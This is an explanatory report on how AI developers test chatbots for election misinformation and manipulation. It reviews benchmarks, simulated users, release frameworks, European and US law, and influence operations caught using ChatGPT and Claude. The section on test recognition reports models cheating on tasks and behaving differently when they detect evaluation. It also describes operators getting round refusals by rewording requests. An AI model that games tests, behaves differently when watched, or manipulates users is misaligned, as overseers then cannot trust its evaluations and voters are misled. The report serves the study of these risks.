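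Lantern's testers could recruit raters with different political views and, separately from the error rate, report the questions on which those raters disagree. Several people would have to read each answer, which would multiply the cost. The testers would also have to admit that some answers have no score, but that is better than letting one rater's politics determine what counts as an error.

### Whether a manipulation test measures manipulation

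Construct validity is how well a test measures what it is named after. A test of "manipulation" might instead measure how emotional a model's language is, or how readily it follows a dishonest instruction. One way to check is to give the same models several different manipulation tests and see whether the results agree.

*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested six leading models on 13,590 scenarios in six settings. In one, the model was a seller answering questions about a product that might have serious defects. In another, it argued the false side of a debate before a jury of language models. In the other four, it bargained over tokens, shared a common fund with other agents, rated candidates as a committee member while secretly favouring one, and sorted an inbox under instructions that discouraged it from passing on certain messages.

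The researchers ranked the models in each of the first five settings, under instructions that permitted manipulation, and compared the rankings. A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they have little relation. The average over the ten pairs of settings was 0.055, and four pairs had negative correlations. For example, the model that ranked as most manipulative in the debate ranked as least manipulative when acting as a seller. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept almost all its tokens out of the common fund, but only 19 per cent of its answers as a seller were misleading or false.

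Six models are too few to rule out a general tendency, because with so few, a single correlation has to reach about 0.9 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The settings also scored different things. The debate score measured how far the jury moved, and the fund score counted tokens withheld, which many people would call selfishness rather than manipulation. But this difference is also a reason to distrust a general "manipulation" score, since the tests may have little in common.

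The cause of the behaviour also varied by setting. Where manipulation meant distorting facts, as in sales, the difficulty of the task mattered most, and models misled buyers more when the product was bad. A test that varied only the instructions would therefore have missed most of what made models mislead buyers. In bargaining and the common fund, rewards and instructions mattered more. Before running the inbox setting, Zaman and colleagues recorded a prediction that instructions would matter most there too, and the results confirmed it.

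A company therefore has to test each use separately. Gemini's rate of manipulative cues in conversations about public policy is weak evidence of how it would behave as a shopping assistant. Lantern's testers would need scenarios about elections, and new ones if the company later used the same model to sell advertising.

### Simulated users who behave unlike people

Many of the tests use a language model to play the user, because people are slow and expensive. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on retail tasks. An AI agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Variation of that size could completely reorder the models in Anthropic's multi-turn election test, where scores ranged only from 87 to 93 per cent.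 The simulated customers were also worse substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English than for other groups.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found that more capable models did not necessarily simulate users more realistically. The simulated users also gave uniformly more positive feedback than the real people did. If Lantern's testers asked simulated voters whether the chatbot had treated them fairly, the answers would probably be too positive.

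Simulated people are an especially poor guide to persuasion. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), models agreed only slightly with people about which arguments would change someone's mind (kappa between 0.08 and 0.18). The models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared six models with 391 people. The models could not predict people's final views at all without knowing their starting views. Even when they knew those views, they couldn't predict which individual comments people would find convincing.

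A better simulator may help. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) describes one that estimates what the imaginary person believes and updates the estimate after each message. It scored 81 for human likeness, close to the human reference score of 80, while ordinary simulators scored 64. Companies could use such a simulator for routine checks between human experiments, but they would need some human data on each new topic to know whether it still worked.

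### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would with a real user. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. These scores are upper estimates of how well models recognise tests in practice, because the researchers asked the models directly.

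It is harder to predict how a model will behave once it knows it is being tested. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that six models behaved less safely in OpenAI's agent tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was meant to measure changed its score substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the score in opposite directions. A model may therefore score badly because it has misunderstood what the test is meant to measure.

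A more recent model did cheat less when told it was being tested. For *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. This was a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

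Refusal tests may somewhat overstate how often a model behaves harmlessly. The most relevant evidence is in Anthropic's system card, which thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of test awareness, it became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse. Anthropic also offers a more reassuring explanation, that wondering about a test may be part of how the model spots misuse. If so, it would be just as wary of a real propagandist. cheema reports that test awareness shaped a choice in 32 per cent of Claude Opus 5's general behavioural audits. The model's election results don't show whether test awareness also shaped its choices in those tests.

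Li and colleagues recommend publishing a measure of the model's test awareness next to each safety score. This is easy to do, but it shows only that a score is suspect, not which way to adjust it. Suppressing the awareness gives a better idea of the size of the effect, but requires access to the model's internals, which outside auditors rarely have. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the tests.

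### Training on the test, and replaying real conversations

A developer can also spoil a test by training on it. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a company that runs a benchmark, then trains its next model on data that happens to include the benchmark. The score goes up, but no one can tell from it whether the model has improved. This can happen by accident when test prompts are on the public web. It can also happen gradually if developers keep fixing the failures they find with one set of questions and then retest with the same set.

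A private set of questions prevents most of this, especially if the people who train the model never see it. Google's assurance evaluations work roughly this way. But outsiders can't check whether the questions are fair, and testers have to keep writing new ones. Scores on a new set aren't comparable with scores on the old one, so testers also have to run the previous model on the new questions.

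OpenAI has developed a method that addresses several of these problems together. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes how its researchers take conversations from a recent product, remove identifying details, and have the new model continue from the same starting point. Because the requests are real, they represent what users ask better than invented prompts do and are harder for the model to identify as a test. The researchers report in a LessWrong post of the same title that the method has already revealed gaps in their ordinary tests.

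Replaying conversations works best for common failures. Anthropic found that about 0.002 per cent of US conversations broke its election policies, so a company would have to search roughly 15 million conversations to find 300 violations. It could use an LLM judge to pick out likely ones, but the judge's errors would then affect the sample. The user's later messages also respond to the old model, so a replay becomes less realistic the longer it continues. Lantern has no user conversations to replay before launch, but its testers could use conversations from an older search product if the company has one and its privacy rules allow it.

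## How test results affect the decision to release a model

Once Lantern's testers have a list of faults, and some idea of how far to trust the scores, the company has to decide what to do about each fault. Suppose they find that Lantern will write a batch of deceptive posts about a candidate if the user asks for them a little at a time. The company could respond in five ways:

| Response | What the company would do | Main drawback |
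|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Reward the model for noticing when small requests add up to a fake campaign | It is slow and can change other behaviour, so testers have to repeat their other tests |
| System prompt | Add a standing instruction about political posts in many voices | The model may stop following it in a long conversation |
| Filter | Have a second model read each conversation and block suspicious ones | It will also block some novelists and honest campaigners |
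| Limited launch | Release Lantern to a small group, or without the ability to write posts | Fewer users will come across the remaining faults |
| Acceptance | Launch anyway and watch for coordinated use | Some deceptive posts will get through |

With the election so close, retraining may take too long. If Lantern runs on another company's model, its developers may not be able to retrain it. They could change the system prompt in an afternoon, but Claude Opus 5 did no better in long election conversations with its safety instructions than without them. The company might therefore add a filter, block requests for multiple posts until after the vote, and accept the remaining risk.

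Google recently used a limited launch for a much larger product, Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model at the time. It withheld the model from the public on 30 September 2026, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced general access 13 days later in *Gemini 4 Argon*. A limited launch gives a company time to improve its safeguards, but two weeks is too short to learn much about slow harms such as a gradual change in users' political views.

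### Who signs off, and what the public sees

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets danger levels for the most harmful capabilities its models could develop. If a model has reached one of these levels, the "appropriate governance function" must find the remaining risk acceptable before Google releases the model. The framework mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews but doesn't identify who makes the decision. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent document, the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

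Google can accept a risk for reasons that have little to do with the model's test scores. It considers how well the safeguards work, how many people will have access and how often people have tried similar misuse. It also considers what other companies have released. If a rival's model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release would add little risk. This is reasonable for one release, but if every developer reasons this way, the least careful company sets the standard for the rest. Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

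Google DeepMind publishes its full test results in safety reports and summarises them in shorter model cards, but it has not always done so on time. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Gemini 2.5 Pro had come out in March without a safety report. Critics said this broke promises Google had made to the US government and at an international summit. A report published after the release comes too late for outsiders to influence the decision.

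### Google DeepMind's level for harmful manipulation

A critical capability level is a level of capability at which a model could cause severe harm unless the developer adds safeguards. In September 2025, Google DeepMind announced one for harmful manipulation. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes it as a way of putting the company's earlier research on manipulation into practice.

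Version 3.1 of the framework, published in April 2026, keeps essentially the same definition. A model reaches the level if it is manipulative enough to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" when interacting with people in certain high-stakes contexts, and this could reasonably be expected to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale".

This definition is hard to meet because the change has to be systematic and the expected harm severe. A model that talks a few people into a bad decision doesn't qualify. "Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI, so harm that ordinary propaganda would have done anyway doesn't count. The framework doesn't list the high-stakes contexts or define "severe" numerically. It also treats manipulation as a form of misuse, in which a person uses the model to cause harm, so a companion app that made users feel guilty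 without anyone intending it would fit the definition poorly.

Google labels its manipulation level "exploratory" because research on severe harm from manipulation is at an early stage, and says it may change the level substantially. In April 2026 it introduced "tracked capability levels", which cover harm that is significant but not severe. It set these levels for weapons and for the risk of losing control of AI systems, but not for manipulation. A model that could swing a close mayoral election might therefore fall below every level in the framework.

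Google tests for manipulation in roughly this order:

1. Before the first public release of a new frontier model, testers run "early warning evaluations", which measure how close it is to each level.
2. They compare the results with an alert threshold, which Google sets slightly below the level itself. This allows for the chance that a later version will reach the level before the next full assessment.
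3. If the model crosses the threshold, experts examine how close it really is, and the company writes a response plan. The plan usually involves more safeguards.
4. If the model has reached the level, Google also needs a safety case, a reasoned argument that its safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

Under the response plan, Google can also move the alert threshold, as long as the experts still consider the model far from the critical level. This is sensible if the original threshold was too low. But Google doesn't publish a numerical threshold for manipulation, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether a change was justified.

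Google doesn't repeat the full assessment for every update, but does so if a new version is meaningfully more capable and the change could undermine its reasons for considering the model safe. Small releases to trusted testers can also go ahead without a full assessment. Most of the capability checks are benchmarks in areas such as coding and reasoning, so an update that made a model more manipulative without improving it in those areas could be easy to miss.

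### What happened with Gemini 3 Pro

Gemini 3 Pro was the first major test of the new level. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a study of 610 people recruited in the UK. Of these, 421 talked to a model assigned to persuade them of a particular position, with a list of manipulative tactics it could use. The other 189 read flashcards. The researchers measured changes in belief and whether people would sign a petition or donate to a cause.

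Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when the researchers encouraged manipulation and when they asked the model only to help a simulated user reach a decision. Both models influenced people significantly more than the flashcards did on most measures. But the researchers found no statistically significant difference in effect between the two models, and the results did not come near the alert threshold. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical level for manipulation or any other risk in the framework, and that it was acceptable to release.

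The increase in manipulative cues had no direct effect on the decision. Google based its decision mainly on efficacy, because the critical level concerns harmful outcomes. A model could use guilt and fear in every conversation and still pass, as long as people ignored it. The framework therefore leaves out process harm (the damage to a person's reasoning), which Google's researchers set out to measure. The company said it would keep monitoring the behaviour and explore further ways to reduce it, so in effect it accepted the risk for now.

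Outside testers also sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and reported a low rate of overtly harmful responses. This seems to conflict with Kowal and colleagues' finding that the same model would argue for almost any harmful position. The outside testers may have asked for harmful material more directly, which models tend to refuse. They also tested a slightly earlier version and scored the responses with their own automatic classifier, which could also have contributed to the difference.

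### Too few people to detect a rise

Kowal and colleagues object that Google's study of Gemini 3 Pro was too small to support its reassuring comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, the odds that a participant's belief would change roughly doubled from the older model to the newer one. But the error bars on some measures covered almost the whole chart, so even a doubling wasn't statistically significant. Kowal and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that Gemini 3 Pro was more persuasive and Google had too little data to confirm it.

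Their objection is about statistical power, the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Suppose the older model changes the minds of 20 per cent of the people it argues against. Their odds of changing are 20 to 80, or 0.25. If the newer model doubles the odds to 0.5, it changes the minds of 33 per cent. That is a large rise, but chance also affects who happens to be in each group, so a small study could easily miss it:

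| True share who change their minds, older and newer model | People per model | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 33% | 50 | About 32% |
| 20% and 33% | 100 | About 57% |
| 20% and 33% | 170 | About 80% |
| 20% and 25% | 1,100 | About 80% |

Google's report doesn't make clear how the 421 participants were split between the models. If half of them, about 210 people, talked to each model, perhaps only half of those began on the opposite side and could have changed sides. The study would then have had only a slightly better than even chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of changing sides, while researchers usually aim for an 80 per cent chance.

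A statistically insignificant result is weak evidence that nothing changed. Suppose 20 out of 100 people change sides with the older model and 30 out of 100 with the newer one. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 22 percentage points, so the newer model could be anything from slightly less persuasive to more than twice as persuasive. Kowal and colleagues are right that a rise is the better guess, but the same wide error bars mean the rise could have been much smaller than a doubling.

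The objection matters less for the release decision itself. Google had to judge whether Gemini 3 Pro was close to a dangerous level, and a model can be much more persuasive than its predecessor and still be far from that level. A small study is enough for this judgment if the top of its confidence interval, the highest plausible effect, is below the alert threshold. Google reported that the results weren't near the threshold but gave no figure for it, so readers can't check this themselves.

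Google has a sensible rule for uncertain cases. If it can't rule out that a model has reached a critical level, it adds safeguards in case it has. Anthropic called its result for Claude Mythos 5.1 inconclusive, and a result like that would test such a rule.

Akbulut and colleagues' later study of 10,101 people measured Gemini 3 Pro's effect much more precisely. But it came out after the release and didn't include Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it can't show whether the effect rose from one model to the next. A company could avoid this problem by deciding in advance how large a rise would worry it, then recruiting enough people to detect a rise of that size. It would also need to keep testing the older model alongside the new one.

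### The Gemini 4 report

The manipulation assessment in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) takes up about 15 pages, compared with three or four for Gemini 3 Pro. It is longer than the report's assessments of weapons or cyber attacks, and it covers how someone might misuse the model, how close the model is to the critical level, and what independent testers found.

The report is less thorough about safeguards. Its sections on how well Argon's safeguards cover dangerous requests and resist attempts to get round them deal with cyber attacks and weapons, but not manipulation. The report therefore explains how Google measured Argon's ability to manipulate people, but not how reliably the released product would refuse to do so. Since anyone can now use Argon, how reliably it refuses matters at least as much for an election.

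### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

When OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, it tracked four risks: persuasion, cyber attacks, weapons and model autonomy. OpenAI rated each model from low to critical on all four, and it could not release a model that still rated above medium on any of them after safeguards. In its August 2024 system card, GPT-4o rated medium for persuasion, the highest rating that allowed release, and low for the other three risks.

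OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked risks in April 2025. Under the revised framework, a tracked risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm has to be immediate or irreversible. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet these criteria and that many of the problems it causes need society-wide solutions. The company said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

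Critics thought this was a mistake. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, pointed to the growing persuasive power of language models. Courtney Radsch, who studies technology and the media, argued that OpenAI had ignored context, because persuasion may be especially dangerous for children, people who know little about AI and people living under authoritarian governments.

OpenAI's case on measurement is reasonable, since tests of manipulation often disagree with one another and even Google calls its own level exploratory. OpenAI's case on speed and permanence is weaker. A false story in the last two days of a campaign can do damage before anyone corrects it, and a country can't easily rerun an election in which some voters were deceived. Persuasion could also contribute to a disaster that meets OpenAI's definition of severe, though proving that a particular model caused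 it would be very hard.

Google agrees that manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and that society can defend itself, but it uses this only to argue against the most expensive protections for the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief would need to copy). It still tests its models for the ability to manipulate people. Under OpenAI's original framework, a high persuasion score could block a release. The 2025 version removed that limit, so OpenAI now has to weigh a worrying result against the reasons to launch.

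OpenAI still limits political campaigning and investigates misuse after release, as it did with the Iranian operatives. These measures can catch a propagandist who uses ChatGPT, but they aren't designed to show before launch whether a new model is much more persuasive than the last one.

### Where other developers put these risks

Anthropic covers harmful manipulation in its Frontier Compliance Framework and tests election misuse separately under its usage policy. It released Claude Mythos 5.1 despite an inconclusive test result, so the framework's thresholds leave plenty of room for judgement.

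xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists harmful manipulation as one of three dangerous capabilities the company assesses, along with weapons and cyber attacks. But testing for an extreme capability doesn't guarantee strong rules on everyday misuse, and xAI had no clear election policy when Bernard reviewed the companies' plans two months later.

Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, published in February 2025, tracks weapons, cyber attacks and advanced autonomy. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published the same month, covers cyber attacks and chemical and biological weapons. Neither framework makes persuasion or misinformation a reason to stop developing or releasing a model. Microsoft handles these risks through its ordinary product reviews and red teaming, and Meta through usage policies and its work against influence operations on its platforms.

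All these companies handle everyday misinformation more similarly than their frameworks suggest. A chatbot that gives one voter in ten the wrong deadline probably wouldn't meet any of their thresholds for catastrophic harm. Product managers and responsible AI teams decide whether the error rate is acceptable, usually without publishing the limit they used. Lantern's company could do better by setting a limit before testing, such as no more than one wrong deadline in 200 answers in either language, and naming the person who can approve an exception.

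### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act has banned certain manipulative practices since February 2025. The ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if four things are true:

- The technique has the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour.
- It appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision.
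- It leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A company can break this rule unintentionally if its system has the effect of distorting people's behaviour. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

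The ban would probably cover a chatbot that used false warnings to frighten elderly users into giving away their savings. It would be much harder to apply to one that used guilt to win support for a tram line, since it isn't clear what significant harm the voter suffers. Lantern's wrong registration deadlines would almost certainly fall outside it, because an unintentional error isn't a manipulative technique. The Act's ban applies whatever a company's tests show, so a low propensity score wouldn't excuse a product that manipulated people in practice.

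The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes closer to regulating the tests themselves. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the Code to show they meet the AI Act's requirements for the most capable general models. Under its safety chapter, signatories must always assess the risk of harmful manipulation, along with the risks of weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control. The Code describes harmful manipulation as strategically distorting beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised messages.

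Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, test the model against it, and report the results to the EU's AI Office. The public may see only a summary. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Code, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, but the EU's AI Act still applies to its models in Europe.

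OpenAI has therefore agreed to assess in Europe a risk it removed from its own framework three months before the Code came out. Google added its critical level two months after the Code came out. Flynn and colleagues present the level as a result of Google's research, but the timing suggests that the Code may also have influenced it. A company that wants to sell a frontier model in Europe now has a legal reason to measure manipulation, even if it doubts the science.

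### What US state laws leave out

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident also has to involve one of a few kinds of behaviour:

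- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyber attack or commits what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It escapes the control of its developer or user.

California's law does not list misinformation or election manipulation among the risks it covers. It does list theft, including theft by false pretences, so it could apply to a model that, acting by itself, defrauded people of more than $1 billion, but not to one that persuaded a million people to stay at home on election day. New York based the final version of its RAISE Act largely on California's law. The act takes effect in January 2027 and also focuses on mass casualties and very large financial losses.

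California's law may still have an indirect effect, because it prohibits a large developer from making materially false statements about whether it follows its own published framework. If a company puts manipulation thresholds in that framework, as Anthropic has, it may have to be truthful about how it applies them. But this gives a cautious company more legal exposure than one that leaves manipulation out.

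Many states also restrict deceptive AI-generated media about candidates. These laws mostly apply to the people who make or distribute a fake, and they don't require a developer to test its image generator before release. The frontier laws don't require anyone to check a chatbot's answers about voting either, so in the United States the company would largely decide for itself whether to test Lantern's answers about registration deadlines.

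## Whether the testing reduces harm in the world

Lantern's company could test carefully and fix every fault on its list without knowing whether it had protected any voters. For testing to stop a deceptive campaign, testers have to find the weakness the campaign would have used, developers have to fix it, and the fix has to hold against real users. The person running the campaign also has to be unable or unwilling to switch to another tool. Even then, testing reduces harm only if the campaign would otherwise have reached people and changed something, such as how they voted.

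### Six conditions multiplied together

Suppose 1,000 operators would try to use Lantern for deceptive campaigns over a year. The numbers in this table are invented, and each row keeps only the campaigns that meet its condition. The last column shows what happens if 95 per cent of operators, rather than half, switch tools.

| Condition | Share | Campaigns left | Campaigns left if 95% switch |
|---|---|---|---|
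| Testers find the weakness | 60% | 600 | 600 |
| Developers fix it | 80% | 480 | 480 |
| The fix holds in use | 75% | 360 | 360 |
| The operator doesn't switch tools | 50% | 180 | 18 |
| The material would have reached people | 20% | 36 | 3.6 |
| It would have changed something | 10% | 3.6 | 0.36 |

Without testing, 20 of the 1,000 campaigns would have done harm (1,000 × 0.2 × 0.1). Testing prevents 3.6 of them, or 18 per cent. If nearly everyone switches, the same work by testers and developers prevents 0.36, or less than 2 per cent. Even if they found and permanently fixed every weakness, that share would rise only to 5 per cent.

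The real benefit could be smaller still, because operators skilled enough to reach an audience are probably also the best at finding another tool. If only one in ten of the operators behind the 20 harmful campaigns stayed with Lantern, testing would prevent 0.72 campaigns (20 × 0.36 × 0.1) instead of 3.6. However, the calculation leaves out any benefit from making campaigns slower, smaller or more expensive without stopping them.

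Testing for unintended mistakes has a more dependable benefit, because a voter who wants the right deadline won't go looking for a wrong one elsewhere. Fixing the house-moving fault cut Lantern's errors from 84 to 6 in 1,200 answers. If 10,000 voters ask about it, about 650 fewer get a wrong answer. If a fifth of those voters would have relied on the wrong answer without checking, and 30% of those who relied on it would have missed the deadline, the fix saves 39 votes. These shares are invented too, but the company could estimate them by surveying its users, which would be much harder to do with propagandists.

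### What investigators find after release

The Iranian operatives whom OpenAI caught using ChatGPT had already got articles past editors. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* describes their campaign and a Russian one. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles by the operatives' seven imaginary reporters, the earliest in July 2025. Most of the outlets were small or medium-sized, but one had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. Nobody knows how many of those followers read the articles.

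NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) names two of the outlets. One was the community section of the progressive US site Daily Kos, where anyone can sign up and post without prior staff review. The other was the British site Middle East Monitor, which published at least 21 articles by four of the imaginary reporters.

The operators used ChatGPT to polish long articles and write pitches to editors. A refusal test would probably have classed these requests as legitimate. Monitoring caught the operation, but OpenAI announced the bans about fifteen months after the first article appeared.

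OpenAI and Anthropic both use the six-category Breakout Scale to judge the reach of influence operations. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the scale reflects how far material spreads across platforms and audiences. Category One material stays within a single community on one platform, and higher categories mean wider public exposure. Anthropic's report covers nine influence operations, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) gives OpenAI's ratings.

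| Operation | Investigated by | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Fake grassroots posts about Kenyan politics | Anthropic | 1 |
| About 70 fake news sites run by an advertising agency | Anthropic | 2 |
| Commercial election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia | Anthropic | 2 |
| Iranian opposition movement in exile | Anthropic | 2 |
| Iranian social media comments | OpenAI | 2 |
| Iranian state propaganda institutions | Anthropic | 3 |
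| Fabricated news videos for rural Bangladesh | Anthropic | 3 |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, linked to UAE officials | Anthropic | 3 |
| Pro-Russian radio in the Central African Republic | Anthropic | 4 |
| Iranian articles by imaginary reporters | OpenAI | 4 |
| Russian operation in Latin America | OpenAI | 5 |
| Writers for Russian state media | Anthropic | Not rated |

The ratings involve judgement. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi videos in Category Three because they appeared on several platforms, although it found no evidence that they had reached a wider audience. The Malaysian operation also used several platforms, with no evidence that it had reached a wider audience, but Anthropic put it in Category Two.

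The operations that reached the most people tended to use established media. OpenAI found that campaigns to place stories in news outlets had apparently reached wider audiences than campaigns that relied on fake accounts. Anthropic found that material reached the largest real audiences when state media broadcast it, including on radio and television. An operator's access to news outlets or broadcasters may therefore matter more than a model's skill at writing posts.

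The Russian operation is the first that OpenAI has placed in Category Five. The operators reported that they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine. The events were to feature Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis. After a Polish news report on one event, a Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country. OpenAI based its rating on that political response.

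The Russian operators behind the widest-reaching operation OpenAI has found used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for their superiors. They also used it to create some fake material, including supposedly leaked documents, but this was a minority of the work. A chatbot that refused every request for disinformation might therefore have done little to limit the operation. The reports are unreliable evidence of its success, because the operators also took credit for events they had not caused.

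An operation rated in a low category can still do serious harm to a few people. In the operation that Anthropic linked to the Iranian opposition movement, the operators used about 8,400 of a real activist's Telegram posts to have Claude imitate him and hold live political conversations with his contacts. They also built profiles of people inside Iran that included their arrest histories. The audience was small, but anyone in Iran who trusted the false activist could have been in danger.

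### What the detected cases leave out

Most of the content Anthropic found drew little or no genuine engagement, and the company stopped several operations before they could build an audience. This isn't enough to conclude that influence operations using AI usually fail. Anthropic chose these cases as its most notable and novel, so they aren't a representative sample even of the operations it detected. Operators who avoid detection may also be more careful and better at reaching people.

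Once a campaign goes live, Anthropic has to rely on public reporting and data from other companies. Two of its nine investigations began with outside tips, one from researchers who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, and one from OpenAI. Anthropic might not have found those operations without them. OpenAI has exposed 30 covert operations in two and a half years, but without an estimate of the total, nobody can tell whether that is most of them or a small fraction.

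The cases also don't show how many campaigns the testing prevented. An operator who gives up when Lantern refuses the first request never runs a campaign for investigators to find. If next year's reports contain half as many cases, operators may have given up, moved to other tools or learned to avoid detection.

Anthropic's report describes some operators who carried on after a refusal. The operator in the Central African Republic wanted to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator turned to claims from anonymous sources instead. In the Malaysian case, Claude identified a fabricated dossier as material for political defamation. The operator then negotiated milder wording and continued building the platform. Someone working on Russian state media content told Claude to drop its warnings that certain claims were unverified.

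Some of these refusals may have protected the people the operators wanted to name, but the operations continued until Anthropic banned the accounts. A single-prompt refusal test would have recorded the first refusal in each case as a success.

### Effects on the 2024 and 2026 elections

The companies' evidence from 2024 points to small effects. Michigan Public (2024) reported in May that AI had helped influence operations produce more content with fewer errors, but that the operations OpenAI found had not reached large audiences. Some of the few genuine replies came from users pointing out that the posts were fake. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, said operators still faced "the old problem of how to get people to fall for it". A later OpenAI report covered attempts to influence elections in the United States, Rwanda, India and the European Union. None went viral, according to SAN's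 news story *OpenAI*.

The evidence from 2026 is more mixed. The network of about 70 fake news sites, which targeted the United States among other countries, published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but most of those Anthropic examined drew little visible engagement. Velez and colleagues' secretly persuasive chatbot had almost no effect on its users' views over eight weeks. But the false video about James Talarico got more than 850,000 views in a day, and Gemini and Copilot then repeated its claim.

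One objection to the view that effects are small is that a few successes can matter more than a low average. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that some AI-generated posts had received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none. An operator who can produce posts cheaply can keep publishing them even if most fail.

Another objection is that reach doesn't measure votes, and an effect on votes could be too small to detect but large enough to decide a close race. Suppose 400,000 voters saw a fake video, and it led one in 100 of them to switch from candidate A to candidate B. Those 4,000 switches would move the margin by 8,000 votes, or 0.1 percentage points in an election with eight million voters. A poll with a three-point margin of error could not detect that change, and few elections are close enough for it to matter. In a mayoral race with 50,000 voters,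 though, 250 switches would move the margin by a full point.

On this evidence, AI-made deception probably changed few votes in either year. That conclusion is weakest for a fake released just before a close vote, because nobody would have time to measure its effect. The small effects also don't show whether the testing worked. AI-made propaganda may never have been very effective, or safeguards and account bans may have kept it from becoming so, and the companies' reports are consistent with both explanations.

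### Switching to another model

Operators often come back after a ban. OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) describes an operation, probably linked to Iran, that OpenAI first stopped in August 2024. The operators returned and used ChatGPT to write comments in English and Spanish, which accounts posing as local residents posted on X. A Russian operation that OpenAI (2025) had exposed also returned, using other companies' AI tools to make videos.

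Banning someone from one product may therefore move part of the work to another. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation through a tip from OpenAI about someone who had returned to OpenAI's platform after a ban. The Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts and had Claude write image descriptions, which another company's model probably turned into pictures. In February 2026, OpenAI warned that operators may use different models for different stages of their work.

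Open-weight models make switching harder to prevent. Their developers publish the trained weights, so people can run the models on their own computers, where no company can ban users or monitor conversations. Users can also train the models to stop refusing requests. Hackenburg and colleagues showed that a small open model could match the older GPT-4o at persuasion after some extra work.

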